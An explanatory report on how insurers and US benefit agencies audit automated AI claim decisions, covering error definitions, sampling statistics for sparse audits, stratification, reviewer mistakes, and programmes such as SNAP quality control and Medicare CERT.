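# Finding Errors in AI Claims Decisions When Humans Audit Only a Few

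## Automated claims decisions, their errors and the people who check them

A claim is a request that an insurer or a public agency pay for something, such as a hospital stay, repairs to a dented car or a month of rent. A claim decision may approve, deny or reduce the request, or set the amount to be paid. Some decisions come before any money is spent, as in prior authorisation, when a health insurer rules on a treatment that a doctor has proposed.

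Clerks and adjusters used to decide claims by reading the file and comparing it with the policy or the statute. Software has long done the simplest comparisons. AI systems now also read invoices and medical notes, judge whether a rule applies, and release payment on many small claims without an employee looking at them. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, 44% of large health insurers reported using AI to adjudicate claims and 37% to handle prior authorisation (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*).

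Some of these decisions are wrong. Automation saves insurers money because staff no longer read every claim, so nobody will review most of the wrong decisions unless a selection procedure happens to pick them or the claimant objects.

### The path of one claim

The German insurer Allianz uses a system called Project Nemo to handle small food-spoilage claims in Australia. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, through the system. A storm cuts the power to her house in Adelaide for 20 hours, food worth AUD 250 goes bad, and she files a claim online. Her submission starts the file, the information that everything later depends on.

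Next the software extracts data from the submission, which is trivial for a web form but harder for a photographed bill. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes the process for pet insurance in Germany. The customer uploads an invoice, character-recognition software turns the image into text, and AI models validate fields such as the invoice date and policy number and compare them with the policy data.

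Next, the system applies the coverage rule, or the eligibility rule at a benefit agency. Nemo splits this work among several AI agents, programs that each carry out one task. One checks that Laura's policy covers food spoilage in severe weather, another looks for a weather event that matches the claim, and a third screens for fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount. Finally, an "audit agent" summarizes what the others did and passes the summary to an employee. This agent is also software, so its summary is not a human audit. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the employee's review.

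So far, the system has produced a recommendation. The decision is what commits the insurer, and in Laura's case the employee makes it. If an insurer has fully automated the claim, the recommendation becomes the decision. Payment or a denial letter follows. A claimant who disagrees can appeal by asking the insurer, the agency or an outside body to decide again.

Laura's story ends well, but it could have gone wrong if the weather agent had looked up the wrong suburb and found no storm. Her claim could then have been denied even if every later step worked perfectly. An employee who checked the weather map would have caught the mistake, but one who read only the summary might have missed it. The rule step can also fail when all the facts are right. Mello and colleagues point out that the data an AI tool relies on may lag behind changes in an insurer's coverage policies.

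### Where a person may check

Pre-decision review happens before a decision takes effect, so a mistake caught there does little more than delay the claim. In German pet insurance, Allianz routes a claim to a human expert when the system is uncertain. This routing misses errors that the system makes with high confidence.

An audit examines a selection of decisions, usually after the money has gone out or the denial letter has arrived. It can still correct the decisions it covers, but it covers few, and much of its value lies in estimating how often the whole system makes mistakes. The auditor needs a record of what the system did. Allianz is developing software with the AI company Anthropic that will log every decision, its rationale and its data sources. Such a log would let an auditor trace Laura's claim back to the wrong suburb, but it would not help with a fact that nobody collected.

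In an appeal, the claimant picks the case and can add documents that neither the software nor any employee has seen. People rarely appeal a payment that is too generous, so appeals mainly uncover wrongful denials and underpayments.

Allianz describes all three checks in a published Q&A on its use of AI. Employees review critical cases and carry out "regular sample checks" on automated pet claims, and a human takes over whenever a customer complains. If the system pays or settles a pet claim by itself, a human reviews it only if it is picked for a sample check or the customer complains.

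### How much insurers automate now

Lemonade, a New York company, sells renters, home, pet and car insurance largely through chatbots. At the end of 2025, its claims bot, AI Jim, took the first report of a loss without human help 96% of the time, and roughly 55% of claims ran automatically from start to finish, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Human experts receive claims the bot has no authority to settle and those it flags as a concern.

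Lemonade's claims handling costs fell from 13% of premiums in the third quarter of 2022 to 7% three years later, according to its *Shareholder Letter Q3 2025* (2025). They were down to 5% by the second quarter of 2026, compared with an industry average of about 9%, according to its *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026). These figures are not evidence of accuracy, because a bot that paid every claim without checking it would also be very cheap to run. Lemonade's loss ratio (payouts plus handling costs, as a share of premiums) fell from 73% to 62% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, which counts against reckless overpayment. But better pricing also lowers that ratio, and so would denying too many claims.

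Software automatically adjudicates around 90% of claims at UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, its chief digital and technology officer, Sandeep Dadlani, told Kell (2025) in *UnitedHealth CTO says AI investments can help a health care system*. The other 10% go through an extra review, mostly because of clerical faults, and 98% of those are approved. "AI is never used to deny a claim," Dadlani said; when the software cannot approve one, a human agent makes the final decision. If these figures are taken at face value, UnitedHealth denies about one claim in 500 (2% of 10%). That is hard to reconcile with Mello and colleagues' statement that many health plans deny a substantial share of claims. Dadlani's figures probably leave something out, perhaps partial denials or claims that the software sends back as invalid.

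In July 2026 Tim Noel, the chief executive of UnitedHealth's insurance arm, said that the company was now automating "very complex claims" it had never expected to automate, and processing them more accurately. PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth Says AI Now Runs Every Function of Its Business* (2026) quotes the remark without an accompanying error rate.

Ping An's *Technology Enablement as a Core Engine of Service Innovation* reports that the Chinese insurer settled 70% of personal injury claims automatically in 2025, the fastest in 51 seconds. Ping An also reports that 59% of life insurance claims that year went through a "quick claim" service with a one-minute review, but does not specify whether a person is involved in the review. Allianz fully automated 49.7% of German pet claims in the same year. These percentages are not comparable across companies because each company chooses which line of business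 to report and how to define "automated".

Humans still make the final decision mainly on denials. UnitedHealth reserves denials for human agents, and Allianz sends potential rejections of Australian food claims to experienced handlers. In its first account of Project Nemo, Allianz also promised that payout decisions would never be automatic, but its later account mentions escalation only for rejections, so it is unclear whether an employee still confirms each payment. For more complicated claims, Allianz uses Insurance Copilot, which makes recommendations, while a claims handler verifies the information and decides on coverage and payout.

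Keeping people on denials protects claimants from the outcome they fear most, but it leaves two gaps. Wrongful approvals, and approvals for too little money, can go out with no human review at all. And the person who signs a denial may be working from a summary that the AI wrote, which, Mello and colleagues warn, can plant an idea of the right answer before the review begins. (Psychologists call the resulting tendency to go along with the machine automation bias.)

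### What counts as an error

A claim decision is an error if its outcome or amount differs from what the stated reference standard would give. The reference standard is either a fuller investigation or the judgment of experts. A software mistake that leaves the result unchanged does not count as an error. For example, if the system misreads the date on an invoice but the actual and misread dates both fall within the policy period, the decision is still right.

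Judged against the standard, an automated decision can wrongly deny a claim, wrongly approve one, or grant a valid claim at the wrong amount. Insurers need to set a tolerance for wrong amounts, or every rounding difference will count as an error. A single error rate combines all three kinds of error, so two insurers with the same rate may treat their customers very differently. Companies do not worry equally about each kind. Lemonade lists among its principal risks the possibility that its algorithms will "overpay claims". It warns separately about denying claims or failing to pay them accurately, without mentioning AI.

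For auditing, it matters more to distinguish errors against the file from errors against the facts, which people often confuse. An error against the file is a decision that a competent reviewer, applying the rule correctly to the same information, would not have made. An error against the facts is a decision that does not fit what happened, as a fuller investigation would establish it. Laura's denial in the spoiled version of the story is both, because the file contained the right address and the storm was real, but a decision can also be only one of the two.

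Suppose a dog owner claims for an operation but forgets to attach the itemised invoice that the policy requires, and the software denies the claim. The denial is correct based on the file if the policy lets the insurer refuse an incomplete claim outright. If the insurer must first ask for the missing invoice, the denial is an error even based on the file alone. In either case, it is a wrongful denial based on the facts, because the operation took place and the policy covers it. If the owner appeals with the invoice attached and wins, the reversal does not prove that the software misapplied any rule.

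Dadlani says that most claims that need the extra review at UnitedHealth have missing or wrongly entered details, and that almost all claims in that review are approved. Dadlani hopes AI will fill in some of the missing information. That could help many valid claims, but a reviewer would find a wrong guess harder to notice than a blank field.

A tenant might declare an income of €1,200 a month and receive €400 in housing support, but earn another €700 from work that the application left out. The rule gives no support at the tenant's true income. The payment is therefore a wrongful approval, even though the software applied the rule correctly to the information in the file. An auditor who rereads the file, however carefully, will agree with the software. Only outside evidence, such as tax records or an employer's confirmation, exposes the error.

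The verdict changes if the law required the agency to consult tax records before paying. Those records are then part of the file even if nobody opened them, and ignoring them is an error when the decision is judged against the file. So "the file" has to mean the claimant's papers plus every record the rules require the decider to consult. Otherwise an agency could lower its error rate by consulting fewer records.

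Neither case settles which standard is right. Error against the file is a fairer measure of the software, while error against the facts is closer to what claimants and taxpayers care about. An error rate is close to meaningless unless the standard is stated, because the same decisions can produce two quite different rates. The count against the facts will usually be higher, but mistakes can also cancel out, as when the software misreads a date and rejects a claim that was fraudulent anyway.

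Some apparent errors are reasonable disagreements. Two good doctors can read the same notes and differ on whether a patient needs a fourth week of rehabilitation. If the AI's decision matches one doctor's view, the other's objection does not make it wrong. A decision is an error only if it falls outside the range of answers that competent reviewers would defend given the same information and the same rule.

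Applying that test takes at least two reviewers who do not see each other's answers. If the first would change 50 of 1,000 decisions and the second supports 35 of those changes, the other 15 remain disagreements until a third reviewer or a clearer rule settles them. Not counting any errors the first reviewer missed, the error rate is then closer to 3.5% than 5%.

Past decisions are a poor reference standard, though a tempting one because an insurer has millions of them. An insurer that scores its AI against its own past decisions measures how well the AI imitates the people it replaced. Mello and colleagues describe AI tools that treat an insurer's historical denials as true signals of what was appropriate, and so entrench old mistakes.

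### Why audits become sparse

An audit rate can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs, a programme executive who has worked in insurance technology, imagines an insurer whose workflow produced 1,000 decisions a week. AI raises the output to 5,000, but the review team does not grow. If the team continues to check 100 decisions a week, its coverage falls from 10% to 2%. Keeping the rate at 10% would take 500 checks a week and five times the reviewing hours. Even the 5% that Arthurs suggests such a firm might settle for would take 250 checks.

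The ratio of staff to claims has fallen at Lemonade, which reports that its claims department shrank over the three years to the third quarter of 2025 while the volume of claims rose more than 2.5 times. Lemonade's letter doesn't include an audit rate. But if the capacity to check claims had changed in proportion to the size of the department, an initial audit rate of 10% would have dropped below 4%.

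Cost also discourages human checking. According to Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025*, the cost of handling a pet claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025. An auditor who costs $42 an hour and spends twenty minutes on each claim adds another $14, so auditing every pet claim would double the handling cost. As automation gets cheaper, human checking becomes more expensive by comparison, even though an auditor's hourly cost has not changed. Claim volume is also uneven, because storms bring thousands of claims at once, when experienced staff are busiest with wrecked houses.

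### The quantities and a running example

Five rates describe such a system. An invented insurer can show how they fit together. Its AI makes 1,000,000 claim decisions a year, and its staff audit a random 2% of them. The values of *p*, *d* and *f* below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any real company. Decisions are judged against the claim file as the reference standard, and none in the example is open to reasonable disagreement.

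| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Error rate | Share of the AI's decisions that are wrong by the reference standard | 5% |
| *a* | Audit rate | Share of decisions that a human examines | 2% |
| *d* | Detection rate | Share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer recognises and corrects | 60% |
| *f* | False-correction rate | Share of right decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer wrongly changes | 1% |
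| *c* | Correction rate | Share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly | 3.95% |

The AI makes 50,000 wrong decisions in the year. Auditors examine 20,000 decisions, and because the draw is random, about 1,000 of these are wrong. The auditors correct 600 and miss 400. They also look at 19,000 right decisions and spoil 190 of them. Altogether they change 790 decisions out of 20,000, which gives the correction rate in the table. In general

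*c* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where the first term counts real corrections and the second counts false ones.

The audit corrects a share *a* × *d* of all errors, here 1.2%. Of the 50,000 wrong decisions, 49,400 stand unless a claimant appeals or some other check finds them. At twenty minutes a decision, the audit takes about 6,700 hours, roughly a year's work for four people. Auditing every decision would take nearly 200 people and, at the same detection rate, would still miss 20,000 errors.

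The insurer knows *a* because it sets the audit rate or can count the audits, and it knows *c* because it can count the changes. It cannot know *p*, *d* or *f* without comparing the auditors' work with a reference standard, and Mello and colleagues note that many insurers do not document the accuracy of the models they deploy. The insurer cannot work out these values from the correction rate alone. An AI that was wrong 10% of the time, checked by auditors who caught only 30.5% of its errors, would produce the same 3.95%.

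## What a random audit of a few decisions can show

A small random audit corrects very few errors, but it can give a good estimate of how many there are.

### How few errors the auditors correct

A random audit corrects a share *ad* of all errors (the audit rate times the detection rate), so the error rate that remains is

*p* − *adp* = *p*(1 − *ad*)

Since *d* cannot exceed 1, auditors who check a random 2% of decisions can correct at most 2% of the errors. False corrections raise the error rate by *a*(1 − *p*)*f*. In the running example, the audit lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.94%, or to 4.96% after counting the 190 correct decisions that the auditors wrongly change. Auditors who instead choose claims that look risky can correct more than 2% of the errors.

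The other way past the limit is to fix the causes of errors. Suppose now that the insurer's AI is wrong 1% of the time and that its auditors are perfect, so they find about 200 of the year's 10,000 errors. If 40 of the 200 came from one outdated coverage table, the table probably caused about 2,000 errors that year. Replacing it prevents a similar number next year, ten times as many as the auditors corrected by hand. Staff can also search the decision log for past claims that relied on the table and reopen them.

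The US Department of Labor requires audits of state unemployment agencies. Their official purpose is to "identify system-wide problems, so that when corrected, future errors can be prevented", as quoted in the National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025). The audits can serve this purpose only if auditors record why a decision was wrong as well as that it was wrong.

### How precisely an audit measures the error rate

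The same 20,000 audits give the insurer an estimate of *p*: 200 errors in 20,000 is 1%. Another random draw might have turned up 185 errors or 215. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of *n* decisions is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which comes to 0.14 percentage points here. The insurer can report an error rate of 1%, give or take 0.14 points. If it repeated the draw many times and worked out an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

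The formula does not include the total number of decisions. A more exact version multiplies the margin by √(1 − *a*), but that factor is 0.99 at an audit rate of 2%. An insurer with 100 million decisions could audit the same 20,000, or 0.02% of the total, and still get a margin of 0.14 points.

A small insurer with 10,000 decisions that also audits 2% gets a much less precise estimate. It checks 200 claims and can expect to find two errors. The formula gives a margin of 1.4 points around an estimate of 1%, so the interval would include error rates below zero, which shows that the approximation is unreliable here. An exact calculation puts the true rate between 0.1% and 3.6%. How well a company knows its error rate therefore depends much more on the number of audits than on the percentage of decisions it audits. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

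### When auditors find nothing

A clean audit does not show that the error rate is zero. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random audits all land on right ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3, and for small *p* the term ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So

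*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, an insurer that audits n randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3/n. That limit is 1% after 300 clean audits and 0.015% after 20,000.

By the same rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one error takes about 3/*p* audits. That is 300 audits if 1% of decisions are wrong and 30,000 if 0.01% are. The insurer with 20,000 audits a year has too few for the 0.01% rate. It would expect to see two errors a year, but in roughly one year out of seven it would see none. A single error also gives staff very little evidence of its cause.

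All this assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. An auditor who approves everything without reading it will produce a clean record however many errors there are. If auditors catch only a fraction *d* of the errors they see, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). When *d* is 60%, the bound is 5/*n*, and the required samples grow to 500 and 50,000.

### How a concentrated fault hides

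Errors often cluster. Suppose the wrong-suburb mistake from Laura's story affects one whole district, which files 500 claims a year, and 20% of those claims end up wrong.

A 2% audit will pick about ten claims from the district. The chance that all ten decisions are correct is 0.8^10, or 11%. That chance is closer to 13% if the draw ignores districts, because the number of audits there then varies and may be well below ten. If auditors catch 60% of errors, the chance of finding none in ten audits is 28%.

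Auditors can't spot the fault from the overall error rate, because a hundred extra errors in a million decisions raise it only from 1% to 1.01%. That increase is far smaller than the margin of error, which is 0.14 percentage points.

Auditors will probably find at least one of the district's errors, and on average they find two. But those two are mixed in with about 200 others from all over the country, and someone has to notice that they come from the same district. Sorting the errors by district only partly solves this. If the million claims fall into 2,000 districts of equal size, chance alone at a 1% error rate will give eight or nine normal districts two or more errors in their ten audits. The insurer would have to audit more claims in every district that looks suspicious. Fifty more in each would take around 500 audits in total and would probably identify the faulty district, since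 it should show about ten more errors and the others usually none or one.

### Dividing the claims before the draw

An insurer that knows which groups matter can set the number of audits in each group in advance. In stratified sampling, it splits the claims into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's error rate by that group's share of all claims:

*p* = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

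Suppose 950,000 of the insurer's million decisions are approvals, 0.5% of them wrong, and 50,000 are denials, 10.5% of them wrong. The overall error rate is still 1%. A simple random sample of 20,000 decisions would include only about 1,000 denials and would measure their error rate to within 1.9 points. If the insurer instead audits 10,000 approvals and 10,000 denials, the margin for denials shrinks to a little over half a point, while the margin for the overall rate stays at about 0.13 points.

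The best split depends on what the insurer wants to know. An insurer that cared only about the overall rate would audit about 3,700 denials and 16,300 approvals, which lowers the margin to 0.11 points.

Auditors who checked 10,000 of each would find about 1,100 errors in 20,000 decisions. Without the weights, they would report an error rate of 5.5% instead of 1%.

Stratification only helps with groups that the insurer thinks to define. The insurer might give denials their own stratum, but it would be unlikely to do the same for one district with a bad weather lookup unless it already suspected the fault. It also cannot make every district a stratum, because 300 audits in each of 2,000 districts would total 600,000.

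### When the auditors make mistakes

Real auditors miss some errors and change some correct decisions to wrong ones, so the correction rate *c* can be higher or lower than the true error rate *p*. In the running example, *c* is 3.95% and *p* is 5%. If *p* were 1%, the same auditors would produce a correction rate of 1.59%, because they would see so many correct decisions that their false corrections would outnumber their real ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true error rate is about 2.4%.

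A larger sample does not remove this bias. If the true rate were 1%, an insurer with 20,000 audits would report 1.59%, plus or minus 0.17 percentage points, and the true rate would lie well outside that interval.

If the insurer knew *d* and *f*, it could rearrange the formula for the correction rate and solve for the error rate:

*p* = (*c* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

It can learn them by having other reviewers repeat some of the audits with more time and evidence. These reviewers should apply the full reference standard and should not see the auditor's decisions. The table below shows how the 20,000 audited decisions divide in the running example, with *p* at 5%. At first, the insurer knows only the bottom row.

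| | Auditor changed the decision | Auditor left it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| AI was right | 190 | 18,810 | 19,000 |
| Total | 790 | 19,210 | 20,000 |

Suppose the insurer re-audits a random 200 of the changed decisions and a random 1,000 of the unchanged ones. It should find that the AI was wrong in about 152 of the 200 (76%) and about 21 of the 1,000 (2.1%). Weighting these error rates by each column's share of all decisions gives the AI's overall error rate: 76% × 3.95% + 2.1% × 96.05%, or about 5%.

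The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The uncorrected figure of 3.95% has a narrower margin, 0.27 points, but its interval is centered on the wrong value. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the small number of missed errors found among the unchanged decisions. Re-auditing 4,000 of those decisions instead of 1,000 would cut the margin to about 0.5 points.

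Re-auditing only the changes would make the estimate worse here. The insurer would discover the 190 false corrections and lower its estimate from 3.95% to 3%, which is further from 5%. Insurers may still be tempted to do this because there are few changes and auditors and colleagues argue about them anyway.

Re-auditing also cannot fix a weakness both sets of reviewers share. If everyone reads the same file, nobody will find the tenant's undeclared job, and the corrected error rate will still include only errors that can be detected from the file.

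### Food assistance in the United States

Three large US benefit programmes run random audits every year and publish the results. Their methods do not depend on whether a caseworker or a computer made the decision, so they would work for AI decisions too.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helps low-income households buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and for how much, while the federal government has historically paid the full cost of benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the quality control procedure. Each month, state administrators draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the case file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances to work out what it should have received.

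The new interview and information bring the reference standard close to the facts and give auditors some chance of finding a job that the household never declared. Auditors also record where in the case each error arose and how, such as an error in wages caused by a data entry mistake. States need this information because any state with an error rate of 6% or more must send the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) a plan to address the root causes of its errors.

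SNAP's payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits issued. It was 10.93% in fiscal 2024 (USDA, 2025) and 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, in fiscal 2025 (FOX 4, *USDA*, 2026).

These figures exclude small mistakes. In fiscal 2024 the auditors ignored payment errors of $56 or less, and the USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) raised the tolerance from $57 to $58. Excluding these errors may lower the reported rates considerably. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group that considers the official rates far too low, cites an analysis of 2013 data by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, which found that errors below the tolerance made up 38% of all misspent dollars. If that share still held, the 2025 rate would be about 17% instead of 10.62%, but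 a twelve-year-old proportion is weak evidence for this estimate.

The official rate also leaves out households that a state wrongly turned away, because the sample contains only households that receive benefits. Before releasing the public data files, the USDA removes households that turned out to be ineligible. The state error rates that Chohlas-Wood calculated from those files were generally a few points below the official ones.

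A 2025 federal law uses the error rates estimated from these samples to decide which states must pay part of their benefit costs. States at 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15%, in most cases from October 2027. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, counts ten states below 6% in fiscal 2025 and seven above 13.33%, which is high enough to qualify for a delay. The remaining 36 may have to start paying in fiscal 2028. Because the rates are estimates, a state whose true rate is 5.8% could owe millions after an unlucky sample, and one at 6.2% could avoid paying.

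### Medicare

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) programme, which audits claims in traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans in which the government pays providers for each service. From 1996 to 2002, government inspectors estimated the error rate from about 6,000 claims a year. CMS says that was enough for a national rate but too few for separate rates by contractor or type of service. CMS enlarged the sample when it took over in 2003, and it now draws about 37,500 claims a year.

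CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes how the agency audits a stratified random sample of claims, including some that its contractors denied. CMS requests the medical records from whoever billed for the service. Nurses, doctors and certified coders then judge whether the contractor paid or denied the claim properly under Medicare's rules. The contractors recover overpayments and repay underpayments in the sample, and providers and patients can appeal.

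CERT counts a claim as an error if no records arrive within 75 days (60 from the 2026 report onwards). It also counts a claim for a blood test as an error if the laboratory sends the results but cannot produce the doctor's order, even though the patient may well have needed and had the test. CERT measures compliance with Medicare's rules, including those on documentation, so its error rate is a poor guide to how much billed care was unnecessary or never provided. CMS warns that it is not a fraud rate.

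CERT estimated that improper payments made up 6.55% of spending in fiscal 2025, or $28.83 billion, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 7.2%. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives 7.66% for the year before, with an interval from 7.2% to 8.1%. The drop of 1.1 points is larger than chance in sampling would usually produce.

CERT's margin of error in 2025 was about 0.65 percentage points, on 37,651 reviewed claims. The simple formula for counting wrong claims would give 0.25. But CERT measures dollars, and a few expensive claims can move a dollar rate a lot. Unequal sampling weights probably add to the uncertainty. An insurer that wants to know how much money it misspends will therefore probably need more audits than one that only wants to count its errors.

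CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) also shows how correcting errors differs from estimating them. Reviewers found $742,459 of underpayments in the sample, which projects to about $957 million across all claims. Repaying only the underpayments they found would settle less than 0.1% of that estimated total.

CMS uses around 100 service strata for most types of claim. It divides some of them further using scores for individual providers, so that it can sample more of those likely to bill improperly, and then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. This breakdown is useful because the national rate doesn't show how much services differ. In 2025, 24.12% of spending on medical equipment and supplies was improper, compared with 3.15% for hospital inpatient care, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*.

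Even so, the sample runs out quickly in small groups. For one category of kidney and urinary tract infections, CMS reviewed 33 claims and estimated underpayments at 1.7%, with an interval from −1.5% to 4.9%. Reviewers also found no errors in the eight doctors' and outpatient billing lines that had already gone through what Medicare calls complex review. If those eight were a simple random draw, the true error rate could still be as high as 31%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 37.5%, because it is only accurate for larger samples.)

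CERT also uses a second, smaller sample to correct a larger one, although it corrects prices rather than reviewers' mistakes. When Medicare denies payment for an inpatient stay, the hospital can often bill again for some of the same services under outpatient rules, so not all of the payment was wasted. Repricing every such claim service by service would be laborious, so CMS reprices a random subsample and applies the result to the total. This lowered the 2025 rate from 6.75% to 6.55%, a difference of $879 million. CMS adjusts only the national rate and the broad hospital totals because it has not repriced enough claims to adjust anything narrower.

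### Unemployment insurance

The Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme checks state decisions on unemployment benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor sets the yearly sample at 360 paid claims in each of the ten smallest states and 480 in every other state. California has the same sample size as many much smaller states, which makes sense because precision depends little on the total number of claims.

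These samples are small, so their margins of error are wide. An example annual report from the U.S. Department of Labor, for a "State ZZ", covers 383 audited cases and $222 million in benefits. It estimates that 11.6% of the money was overpaid, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, which is between $18 million and $34 million. That is precise enough to show that overpayment is a serious problem there, but if a state cut its rate by two points, one year's sample would not be enough to be sure that the rate had fallen.

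The specimen state also failed to draw a sample in three weeks of the year. The audit would have missed a fault that affected only those weeks, such as a bad software update that staff later reversed.

The programme also requires states to audit a random sample of denied claims, which SNAP's payment error rate does not cover. The U.S. Department of Labor reports the results separately for three kinds of denial. Monetary denials go to people whose past earnings were too low, separation denials depend on why someone left a job, and nonseparation denials cover other grounds, such as not looking for work.

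An insurer that audited only the claims it paid would never find a wrongful denial, however many it checked. Appeals would reveal some, but only when people knew how to object and had the energy. A random sample of denials also includes claims from people who didn't appeal.

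## Sending reviewers to the decisions most likely to be wrong

Reviewers correct more errors in the same hours if they check the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the insurer in the running example, whose AI gets 5% of a million decisions wrong, can pick out 100,000 decisions of which 23% are wrong. Reviewers who spend their 20,000 checks on that group will see about 4,600 errors, compared with 1,000 in a random sample. If they catch 60% of the errors they see, they will correct 2,760 instead of 600.

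### Three ways to choose a case

A risk score estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong. A statistical model, trained on claims that people have already checked, calculates the score from features such as the claim's size or the claimant's income. Staff open the highest-scoring file first and work down the list. The score doesn't indicate where in the file an error might be, and there may not be one.

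An AI checker reads the file again and flags a specific discrepancy, such as a payslip that shows €1,900 a month when the system has €1,200. The reviewer only has to settle that point.

Escalation relies on the deciding model itself. The model reports how confident it is, and claims below some threshold go to a person.

The choice matters in the wrong-suburb version of Laura's food-spoilage claim. The weather agent found a clear record of calm weather, but for the wrong suburb, so the system would probably have reported high confidence and not escalated the claim. A checker that compared the suburb in the weather search with the policy address would have flagged the mismatch. A risk score would have helped only if earlier reviews had found many errors in similar claims, which is unlikely when the fault is new.

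The tenant with the undeclared job is harder to catch. The documents in the file all agree, so a checker has nothing to flag and nothing lowers the deciding model's confidence. A risk score might still flag the case, because past investigations may have found hidden earnings in many similar households. But the reviewer would still need evidence from outside the file.

### A simulation with food assistance records

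Chohlas-Wood used a simulation to compare risk scores, AI flags and a combination of the two as ways to choose SNAP cases for review before benefits go out. The simulation starts from errors that quality-control auditors had already found. It assumes how many of them an AI and a reviewer would catch, and no AI checker read any case files.

The risk scores come from a model trained on real records from fiscal 2022 and 2023. It ranked the households of 2024 using their size, income, deductions, housing costs, benefit amount and the time since their last approval. In the median state, it ranked a household with an error above one without 77% of the time. Reviewers then check certain parts of each file, such as earned income. Each part takes ten minutes to check, and if it contains errors, the reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting them all.

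The AI flags are hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood sorted the recorded errors by cause and assumed that an AI could detect data-entry mistakes, misapplied policy and faulty arithmetic, but not income that the household never reported. In the simulation, each detectable error has an 80% chance of being flagged, and enough false flags are added that 80% of all flags mark real errors. A simulated reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged.

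On these assumptions, reviewers who work through flags spend about eight minutes per corrected error. When they search without flags, they spend 200 minutes per corrected error if one in ten of the file parts they search contains an error. But flags run out, so in the combined method reviewers first check all the flags, starting with the riskiest households, and then search households without flags.

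Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) started at or above the 6% error rate at which states will have to share benefit costs. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. In the 25 where risk scores and the combined method both succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much at the median. Flags alone fell short in Massachusetts, for example, because the state was still above 6% after reviewers had corrected every error an AI could detect.

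Chohlas-Wood then changed the assumptions one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Median cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of the combined method |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 |
| A flag takes 2.5 minutes, or 10 | 8.0, or 4.2 |
| An ordinary check takes 5 minutes, or 20 | 3.5, or 14.0 |
| An ordinary check succeeds 80% of the time, or 90% | 2.8, or 2.5 |
| Risk scores rank pairs of cases correctly about 95% of the time | 4.0 to 4.7 |
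| Risk scores identify every case with an error | 3.0 |

The combined method took less reviewer time in most jurisdictions throughout the simulation, but the "seven times" figure depends heavily on how long each check takes. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case. That averages less than 2.5 minutes for each part of the file, faster than any ordinary check in the simulation. At that speed, the multiple would fall below 3.5 if flags still took five minutes to check.

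The range of errors an AI can detect matters most when flags are used alone. Flags alone brought 14 of the 27 jurisdictions below 6% with a narrower list of detectable errors, and all 27 with a list that included unreported income. The combined method brought 25 below 6% with the narrower list and all 27 with the broader one.

Chohlas-Wood did not separately vary the share of flags that point to real errors. If that share were 20% instead of 80%, reviewers would need about 31 minutes per correction instead of eight, and many more households might face pointless requests for documents. The simulation also overstates what ordinary checks can do. It assumes a successful check corrects every error in that part of the file, including undisclosed income, which a reviewer with ten minutes and the same papers as the AI would rarely find. The costs also exclude building the AI checker. The study makes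 a good case for a pilot, but a state can't use it to predict how much money it would save.

### How often models guess

Escalation costs less than either method because it needs no second system, but it only works if the deciding model expresses doubt when it should. Models vary widely in how well they do this. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, asks them factual questions on many topics and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

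If the models handled claims as they handle these questions, out of 1,000 claims that each model could not decide correctly, Argon would escalate 960 and GPT-6.2 Astra would escalate 410. The real gap may be smaller, because claims differ from quiz questions and an insurer can instruct a model to be cautious.

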